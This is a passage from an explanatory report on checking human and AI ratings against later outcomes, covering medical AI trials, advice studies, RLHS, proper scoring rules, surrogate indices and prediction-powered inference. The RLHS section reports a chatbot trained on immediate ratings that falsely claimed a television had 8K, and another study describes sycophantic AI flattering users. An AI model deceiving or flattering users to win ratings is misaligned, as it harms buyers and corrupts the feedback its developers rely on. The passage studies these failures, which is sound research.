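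A later trial used a firmer outcome, expert-confirmed treatment failure within 14 days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 Penda clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records and again preferred those from the AI group, where the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high. Yet treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

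So ratings clearly improved, but patients benefited little or not at all. One likely reason is that few patients could have benefited. If 2 percent of treatments fail, a tool that prevents a fifth of the failures helps only 4 patients in 1,000. Another likely reason is that the experts saw only the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the first study, the median note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the higher ratings may reflect better notes rather than better care. The later trial, for example, found no detectable improvement in the correct use of antibiotics, although that comparison included only 315 patients with fever.

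Patients' reactions can mislead too. In the first study, 7.9 percent of the patients who had received a drug that physicians judged inappropriate later sought care elsewhere on their own, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content when they got the medication they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a similar conflict in an experiment that gave patients a chatbot to prepare for seeing a doctor. Doctors prescribed fewer of the kinds of drugs they tend to overuse, which probably improved care, but patients reported lower satisfaction. Some of the survey estimates were imprecise.

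### Advice that people follow and like

People who rate personal advice they received also experience its outcomes, unlike the raters in the medical studies, so they might be expected to know whether it helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

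Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. They rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not followed it. The gap was just as large in the control group, where a chatbot made suggestions about people's hobbies, so it does not show that the advice worked. Well-being at follow-up did not differ between the advice and control groups (a difference of −0.02 on the study's combined scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

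People who said immediately after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so. The study is limited to a single conversation with one model, and personalised advice led to slightly higher well-being than general advice. Even so, a developer who had surveyed only the groups that received advice would have concluded that following it made people feel better.

People may even prefer an assistant that leaves them worse off in some respect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including one experiment that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Most participants who could choose a response style preferred it because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice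 was better. After three weeks with it, people reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social contacts. Ratings from such users would reward flattery, a problem that became public in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

### Student evaluations

An older example comes from university teaching, where students rate a course long before they know how well it prepared them. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used data from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random, uses the same syllabus and exams for all sections of a course, and requires students to take certain follow-on courses. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each professor's effect on marks in the first course and in later ones.

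According to *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, a blog post about the paper, the data covered more than 10,000 students, and the two effects had a small negative correlation. Another post, *student evaluations and teacher quality* (2010), reports that student evaluations rose with marks in the current course and fell with marks in later courses. One explanation is that some professors prepare students closely for the exam, so their students get good marks and like the course but learn less that lasts.

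This comparison is close to a test of trial-level surrogacy, with each professor as a treatment. It shows that two quick measurements, here student evaluations and exam results, can agree with each other and still both predict later outcomes in the wrong direction. A dean who checked one against the other would have been falsely reassured. The data come from one unusual institution and the correlation is small, so the comparison does not show that popular professors are generally bad.

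### Ratings before and after the outcome: RLHS

None of these studies trained a model on the ratings they collected. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did so, and compared ratings given before and after the rater learned the outcome. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It rests on a distinction between two ways to value a conversation. Let $s$ be the facts, such as which features a television has, and $z$ the user's state of mind after the chat. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the benefit the user can expect from acting on the chat if the facts are $s$. In simplified notation,

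$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s,z)].$$

The foresight value uses the user's belief $b$ about the facts, which depends on what the chatbot said. The hindsight value takes the facts from a world model $P^W$, which simulates outcomes without relying on the chatbot's claims. With the hindsight value, the chat can still affect what the user buys but not the estimate of what the purchase leads to.

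Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. This one doesn't. After an honest answer, the buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has 8K, so the foresight value of buying is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. After a false claim, the buyer thinks the chance is 90 percent, and the foresight value rises to 0.8. The hindsight value of buying is −1 in either case. Training on foresight values therefore rewards the false claim.

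Liang and colleagues also show how far ahead an evaluator has to look. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps after the chat, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for $N=0$, about 1.1 for $N=20$ and about 0.13 for $N=40$. The result covers the length of the view and not its accuracy, so a long but wrong simulation gets no guarantee from it.

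#### The three tasks and the utility measure

The experiments covered advice on which product to buy, which restaurant to visit and which online course to take. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible feature descriptions per category. The chatbot had the full list, but the user had to ask the chatbot for this information. The user needed one particular feature and, in some versions, also wanted a low price.

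The utility of the choice was:

- 0 if the user chose nothing;
- −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature;
- the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, if the choice was suitable.

In one example, a simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper of these would score 1, and buying the other would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The third television cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third one also had 8K, and the customer bought it.

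#### What happened in training

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. In each comparison, a simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores and picked the better service. With immediate feedback, the customer chose right after the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the purchased item met the requirement. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to a range of −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike DPO, uses a separate reward model.

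| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, though nearly all gave top ratings. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction but made utility positive. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, its simulations were less accurate, but utility under PPO still reached 0.12. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

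#### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, about 100 per version. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

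| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher first ratings also tended to have higher utility. The study found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This difference in how first ratings relate to utility is a form of proxy drift, caused here by a change of policy.

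#### What was simulated

Language models supplied all the training feedback. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, played the customer, chose the purchases, simulated the outcomes and made the comparisons. The product lists came from templates, and a fixed formula determined the utility. Human participants took part only in the tests, where they read replies that the chatbots had generated in advance. They spent no money and received no products, so the study did not measure any real later outcomes.

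Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as the model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95 percent of the time. Agreement in all ten scenarios is encouraging, but ten are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75 percent. The study is therefore strong evidence that training on immediate ratings can produce false claims, but weaker evidence about how much hindsight would help with real customers.

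Ratings given with partial hindsight can also miss a better option that the customer never learns about. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and did not mention another for $770 that also had them. The customer had no reason to complain because the product was suitable. The invented retailer's 60-day outcome has the same gap, because buyers may keep a product without ever learning that a cheaper one would have met their needs.

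### Scoring and correcting individual raters

Suppose the retailer hires reviewers to read finished chats and wants to know whose judgment to trust. It can ask each reviewer for the probability that the buyer will keep the product, then compare the answers with the outcomes after 60 days. The Brier score makes this comparison using the squared error $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the buyer keeps the product and 0 if the buyer returns it. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the buyer keeps the product and 0.81 if the buyer returns it.

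The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that raters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a reviewer believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The plain error $|p-y|$ lacks this property. A reviewer who believes the chance is 70 percent expects an error of 0.42 from saying so, but only 0.30 from claiming to be certain. Paying reviewers by that measure would encourage them to exaggerate.

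Suppose buyers kept 80 of 100 products. The first reviewer said 95 percent every time and scores 0.183. The second said 80 percent every time and scores 0.160. The third said 90 percent for 80 of the chats, where buyers kept 72 products, and 40 percent for the other 20, where they kept 8. This reviewer scores 0.120. The second and third reviewers are both well calibrated, meaning their probabilities match the observed shares, but only the third gave higher probabilities to the chats where buyers were more likely to keep the product.

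If a reviewer is consistently too optimistic, the retailer can correct the reviewer's numbers instead of discarding them. The simplest correction subtracts the reviewer's average error. With few outcomes per reviewer, however, that average is mostly noise. Statisticians therefore shrink it towards the average for the whole group:

$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta^{\text{group}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

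Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true errors across reviewers, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of reviewer $j$'s estimate. Suppose reviewers overestimate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between them, and one reviewer overestimated by an average of 20 points across 25 chats. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 40 points around the predictions, the estimate from 25 chats has a standard error of $40/\sqrt{25} = 8$ points. The weight on this reviewer's estimate is $36/(36+64) = 0.36$, and the correction is $0.36 \times 20 + 0.64 \times 5 = 10.4$ points. With 400 chats, the weight would be 0.9 and the correction 18.5 points. The retailer has only 400 outcomes in total, so it would rely heavily on the group average.

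Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this formula to reward models. Some people use the whole of a 0–100 scale and others only the top half, so the method fits a line for each rater,

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j \hat r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score for reply $i$ and $s_{ji}$ is the rater's own score. It then shrinks the slope $\alpha_j$ and the offset $\beta_j$ towards the group. In a dataset with 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a rater's scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with shrinkage, which is 8.6 percent below the first figure. Most of the gain thus came from treating raters separately. Part of it appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward scores, so it came simply from learning who rates high and who rates low. On some other base models the method made predictions worse.

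The correction matters when a developer compares scores across raters or adds them to another signal. It does not change which of two replies one rater prefers, because a line with a positive slope preserves their order. Raj also fits the lines to people's ratings rather than to outcomes, so the method predicts what a rater will say, whether or not the rater is right. A developer who has outcomes can replace $s_{ji}$ with the outcomes and $\hat r_i$ with the rater's own scores. Correcting the average of many ratings is easier because it does not require enough outcomes to fit a line for each rater.

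### Feedback to raters

Raters may improve if they see how their past judgments turned out, but experience alone may not be enough. After finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's first trial still wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the subgroups, METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in the value of their work, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier trial in mind. This is weak evidence that feedback improves judgments, because the staff may also do work where AI helps less.

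The Penda clinicians got feedback within seconds. Over the first study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a serious warning fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those who did not. Rapid feedback evidently changed their habits, but it taught them what triggers the tool's warnings, which may differ from what helps patients recover. Feedback from outcomes avoids that problem but arrives late. The retailer's reviewers would have to wait two months to learn how a chat turned out, so the retailer would do better to show them a summary, such as "you said 90 percent for these 50 chats, and 38 buyers kept the product".

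### Why agreement is not accuracy

Companies that cannot wait for outcomes often check whether raters agree with each other. Low agreement is a warning sign. When two physicians graded the same Penda visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But even high agreement does not show that the raters are right.

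A company that chooses reviewers by how often they agree can end up with the less accurate ones. Suppose two reviewers predict whether the buyer in each of 100 chats will keep or return the product. Both trust confident advice about sizes, and both are wrong about the same 20 chats, so they agree on all 100 but are right about only 80. Two other reviewers are each wrong about 10 chats, but not the same ones. Each is right about 90, yet they agree on only 80.

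Adding raters does not solve this. Suppose each rating has a shared error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ and an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The average of $n$ ratings then has an error with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2/n}.$$

If raters share an error of 10 points and each has an individual error of 20, the typical error of their average rating is 22.4 points for one rater, 14.1 for four and 10.2 for a hundred. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 10. The shared error cannot be detected from the ratings alone, because it moves all of them in the same direction. In METR's trial, the developers, machine learning experts and economists all expected AI to save time, and only the measurement showed that they were wrong.

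Language models that act as raters can share errors with the system they grade. In the Penda study, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, but its ratings showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 13 percent. Korom and colleagues point out that AI Consult also uses a language model to assess clinicians' notes, so another language model may give good ratings to the same notes that AI Consult does. They suggest using such models to rate more visits after checking a sample of the ratings against physicians' ratings. That check would miss errors that the physicians and the model share.

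To find errors that its reviewers share, the retailer has to collect outcomes for chats they all approved, as well as for those they disagreed about. Suppose the reviewers expect buyers to keep 90 percent of the products after unanimously approved chats, and the retailer follows up a random 100 of these chats. If buyers kept only 75 of the products, the standard error would be about 4 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. If the retailer followed up only the disputed chats, it would miss the 20 mistakes that both reviewers made.

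## How can a few outcomes correct a large number of ratings?

If a follow-up of 100 approved chats shows that the reviewers' predictions are 15 points too high, the retailer can subtract 15 points from their predictions for similar chats, including thousands whose outcomes nobody has checked. Two statistical methods develop this idea. With a surrogate index, researchers learn from older or separate data how early measurements relate to the outcome, and use that relationship to predict outcomes that have not happened yet. With prediction-powered inference, they measure the outcome in a random sample of the cases they are studying, and use the average prediction error in that sample to correct the predictions for all of them.

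### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start from a common problem in economics. An experiment records who received a treatment $Z$, some early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$, such as age and past earnings, but the outcome $Y$ lies years ahead. A second dataset, such as government records on other people, contains $S$, $X$ and $Y$ but not the treatment. The researchers fit a model to the second dataset that predicts the outcome,

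$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x,\ \text{second dataset}],$$

and apply it to everyone in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

If the model is linear, researchers can estimate the effect on a later outcome by multiplying and adding. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each point in mathematics goes with $100 more in later yearly earnings, and each point in reading with $50. The estimated effect on earnings is then $4 \times 100 + 2 \times 50 = 500$ dollars a year. The weights on the early measurements come from the older data, so researchers do not have to choose them.

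Besides a randomised (or suitably adjusted) experiment, the method needs two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** among people in the experiment with the same $S$ and $X$, the outcome is independent of the treatment. This is Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to a whole set of measurements.
- **Comparability:** people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

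Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. Researchers cannot test either assumption with the two datasets alone, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

Surrogacy becomes more plausible with several early measurements. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, but a misleading headline also attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. An index based on clicks alone would overrate the misleading advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the shop's website would probably reduce the error.

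### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and official records covered their employment for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

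Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside to imitate researchers who could not wait for them. They fitted the index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had taken part in the programme there. The early measurements were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last. All figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

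| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the average effect after six quarters was almost twice the nine-year effect. The index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect. Its standard error was also half that of the nine-year experiment, because predictions vary less from person to person than actual employment does. That standard error is meaningful only if the two assumptions hold. With one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points, which was far too low, even though its standard error was only 0.3.

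Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also test the assumptions. With one quarter of early data, treated people later worked 5.2 points more than people in the control group with the same early record, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap about three times its standard error. The index may still have done well because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract the control group from the treated group. The gap causes bias only if it varies with the early measurements that the treatment changes.

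If researchers drop either assumption, the six-quarter data barely constrain the effect. It could lie anywhere between −18.6 and 12.4 points without surrogacy, or between −7.6 and 19.4 without comparability. Athey and colleagues also knew the nine-year result when they judged six quarters to be enough, whereas researchers studying a new programme would not have that result. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments. This is sensible, though an index that worked for one kind of programme may not work for another.

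*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden factors, such as ability, that affect both early employment and later earnings. Its method needs two imperfect signs of the hidden factor, for example a test score from before the training and a survey of people's confidence in their job search afterwards. For Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. It cannot detect an effect of the treatment that bypasses the early measurements. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) warns that surrogacy and comparability may both fail in many common online experiments.

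### Adding the average error

The retailer needs neither assumption if it can measure some outcomes under the version it wants to judge. Let $f$ be a prediction of the outcome based on the rating. The average outcome is always the average prediction plus the average residual, where the residual is the outcome minus the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y-f].$$

The retailer can estimate the first term from all its rated chats, because it doesn't need outcomes for that, and the second from the audit sample. With $N$ rated chats and $n$ audited ones, the estimate is

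$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method under that name for machine learning predictions and extended it to quantities other than averages. The formula for an average is older. Survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues note in *No Free Lunch* (2025). The estimator is unbiased however poor the predictions are, as long as the audit sample is random and the retailer did not use the sample's outcomes to build the predictions. If the predictions are 30 percentage points too high on average, the residuals average −0.30 and the correction removes the error.

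#### The calculation for 10,000 chats

Suppose the retailer now looks only at shoes, which buyers return more often than its other products. It has 10,000 rated chats about shoes and a random audit sample of another 400. A model fitted to last year's chats turns each rating into a predicted probability that the buyer will keep the shoes.

| | 10,000 rated chats | 400 audited chats |
|---|---|---|
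| Average prediction | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Average outcome | Unknown | 0.60 |

The average residual is $0.60 - 0.70 = -0.10$, so the corrected estimate is $0.72 - 0.10 = 0.62$. This is 0.02 higher than the average outcome in the audit sample because the audited chats happened to have slightly worse ratings than the rest. The gap of 0.02 between the average predictions could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.014. A gap of 0.10 would suggest that the audit sample was not random.

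Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the predictions and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the residuals. Suppose these are 0.08 and 0.16. The variance of the outcome is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. With the 400 outcomes alone, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.24/400} \approx 0.024$. With the ratings, it is

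$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.16}{400}} = \sqrt{0.000008 + 0.0004} \approx 0.020.$$

To get the same precision without ratings, the retailer would need $0.24/0.000408 \approx 590$ outcomes, so the 10,000 ratings replace about 190 outcomes. More ratings would add almost no precision, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the audit sample. Even a million ratings would raise the equivalent number of outcomes only to 600. Auditing another 400 chats would reduce the standard error to about 0.014.

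Chen, Guo and Li offer a rule of thumb for planning an audit. If there are many more ratings than outcomes, the number of outcomes needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. Here $R^2$ is one third. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions of the assistant, the retailer would need about 4,200 outcomes per version without ratings and 2,800 with unlimited ratings. It has only 400 outcomes, which is too few even with the ratings.

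#### One correction for each version

The retailer should estimate the average residual separately for each version. Suppose buyers keep 60 percent of the shoes under both versions, but predictions average 0.70 for the old version and 0.80 for the new one because the new one flatters shoppers. If the retailer pools the audits, it subtracts 0.15 from both predictions and gets 0.55 and 0.65, so the new version seems better by 0.10 when it is no better. With separate corrections, both estimates are 0.60.

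Separate corrections need outcomes for every version, which is difficult when there are many. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) propose learning how scores translate into outcomes from all the other tasks, then estimating the average residual only from the task in question. They used the method to study whether language models answered questions about the 2024 American election differently depending on what the models were told about the user. Another language model scored the differences between answers, and people judged them for comparison. The method gave narrower intervals, but they prove that in large samples it can improve on a well-chosen weight for the scores only if the relationship between scores and outcomes is not a straight line. That could be true of star ratings, if buyers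 return purchases far more often after giving two stars than three, but about equally often after giving four and five.

#### Other ways to correct a yes-or-no judgment

Developers can use the same calculation to evaluate AI models, with an automatic judge in place of the human rater and human labels in place of the outcomes. *AutoEval Done Right*, presented in 2025, does this for paired comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on language models' answers.

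*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction from medical testing. Suppose an automatic judge predicts whether buyers will keep their shoes. It predicts "keep" for 90 percent of those who keep them and 30 percent of those who return them. If it predicts "keep" in 66 percent of all chats, the true share $\theta$ of buyers who keep their shoes satisfies $0.66 = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta)$, so $\theta = 0.60$.

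This correction is valid, but the retailer has to estimate the 90 and 30 percent from its audit and then divide by the difference between them, which magnifies the errors. With 400 audited chats and 10,000 others, this correction has a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 points for the audited outcomes alone and 2.2 points for the residual correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples the residual correction always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

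#### Building the predictions from the same outcomes

Many developers have no older outcomes and must fit the prediction model to the audit sample. The model then fits those outcomes better than it would fit new ones, so the residuals look too small. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) with 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled cases, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time.

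Cross-fitting avoids most of this problem. The retailer could divide its 400 audited chats into five groups of 80, fit the model to four groups, and calculate residuals for the fifth. It would repeat this until every chat had a residual from a model that did not use its outcome. In the simulation, cross-fitting raised the coverage to 94 percent. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that a cross-fitting method also gives more precise results than setting aside part of the labelled data to fit the model.

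### When the ratings make the estimate worse

If the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, subtracting them adds noise. With the same variances as before but no correlation, the residual variance is $0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32$. The standard error rises to 0.028, about what the retailer would get from 300 outcomes without ratings, even though it has 400. The estimate is still unbiased, but it would have been more precise if the retailer had ignored the ratings.

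Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the predictions by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average outcome in the audit sample, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average predictions in the rated and audited chats. A weight of 0 uses the outcomes alone, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The variance is lowest at

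$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

In the shoe example, the covariance is 0.08, so the best weight is $0.08/(1.04 \times 0.08) = 0.96$. This weight only changes the estimate from 0.620 to 0.619. The weight matters more when the predictions are poor, as the next table shows for the same 400 outcomes and 10,000 ratings.

| Correlation of prediction and outcome | Equivalent outcomes, full correction | Equivalent outcomes, best weight |
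|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 440 |
| 0.58 (the shoe example) | 590 | 590 |
| 0.80 | 950 | 1,040 |

With a correlation of 0.30, the full correction does not improve the estimate, even though the ratings contain information about the outcome. When predictions vary this much, subtracting them in full helps only if their covariance with the outcome is larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply the weighted correction to loss functions, so developers can use it to fit models as well as to estimate averages.

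#### Too few outcomes to choose the weight

The retailer does not know the best weight and has to estimate it from the same audited outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone, but their proof applies to large samples. With few labels, the estimated weight can be so inaccurate that the result is worse than using the labelled data alone.

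Eyre and Madras showed this in *Regression for the Mean* (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They used more than 50,000 language model answers that humans had labelled for whether the model refused the request. For each sample size, they drew a few labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones, estimated the refusal rate, and compared it with the true rate, repeating this 350 times. Across all models, the tuned method had a lower error than the labels alone. Results for individual models varied widely, with an error about 30 percent lower for one model and up to 20 percent higher for another.

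Eyre and Madras suspect that the method did badly where the predictions had a low variance, which for yes-or-no predictions means that one answer was rare. This could matter because a single buyer can then decide the sign of the estimated weight. Suppose the retailer has audited 20 chats, and the model predicted "keep" for 19 of them and "return" for one. Of the 19 buyers, 12 kept their shoes, or 63 percent. The weight is essentially the share kept after "keep" minus the share kept after "return". If the last buyer returned the shoes, the weight is 0.63. If that buyer kept them, it is −0.37, and the retailer would treat predictions of "keep" as evidence that buyers will return their shoes.

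Their remedy comes from ridge regression, a standard way to stabilise estimates from small samples. It adds a positive number $\alpha$ to the variance in the denominator:

$$\hat\lambda_\alpha = \frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(Y,f)}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(f)+\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ equals the variance, the two possible weights shrink to about 0.32 and −0.18. Eyre and Madras choose $\alpha$ by testing different values on parts of the labelled data. Where the original tuning increased the error by 20 percent, the ridge version reduced it by about 10 percent compared with labels alone. The advantage was greatest with about 20 labels and disappeared as the sample grew.

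Mani and colleagues worked out that, for normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of predictions, tuning helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes. This threshold is 0.35 for 10 outcomes, 0.24 for 20 and 0.05 for 400. The formula is different for yes-or-no outcomes, but the retailer's correlation of 0.58 is well above these values. Tuning would stop helping if the retailer split its 400 outcomes among 100 kinds of shoe and chose a separate weight for each, because the threshold for 4 outcomes is 0.71. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same outcomes for the weight and the estimate tends to make intervals too narrow, so cross-fitting is useful here too. A retailer with very few outcomes could also fix the weight in advance, using older data.

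### Audits that are not random

A retailer may want to audit chats with unhappy customers more often, because they are more likely to show what went wrong. This is fine if it records each chat's chance of selection. Suppose it now draws its 400 audited chats from the 10,000 rated ones, taking 200 of the 2,000 with low ratings and 200 of the 8,000 with high ratings. The average residual is −0.02 for the low-rated chats and −0.12 for the high-rated ones. The plain average over the audit sample is −0.07, which would give an estimate of 0.65. This estimate is too high because the sample overrepresents low-rated chats, where the predictions were nearly right.

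To correct this, the retailer divides each residual by the probability $\pi_i$ that it would audit that chat:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{D_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-f_i)\right],$$

where $D_i$ is 1 for audited chats and 0 for the rest. A low-rated chat had a 10 percent chance of selection, so each audited one represents 10 chats. A high-rated chat had a 2.5 percent chance and represents 40. The weighted average residual is

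$$\frac{200 \times 10 \times (-0.02) + 200 \times 40 \times (-0.12)}{10{,}000} = -0.10,$$

and the estimate is again 0.62. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, trace the version with equal probabilities to a 1994 paper on missing data, and show that prediction-powered inference belongs to the same family of methods. 

Weighting becomes unreliable when some probabilities are very small. If the retailer audits only two chats in a group of 1,000, each represents 500 chats, and one buyer's decision moves the overall estimate by 5 points. The retailer can prevent this by setting a minimum number of audits for every group.

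#### Selective labels

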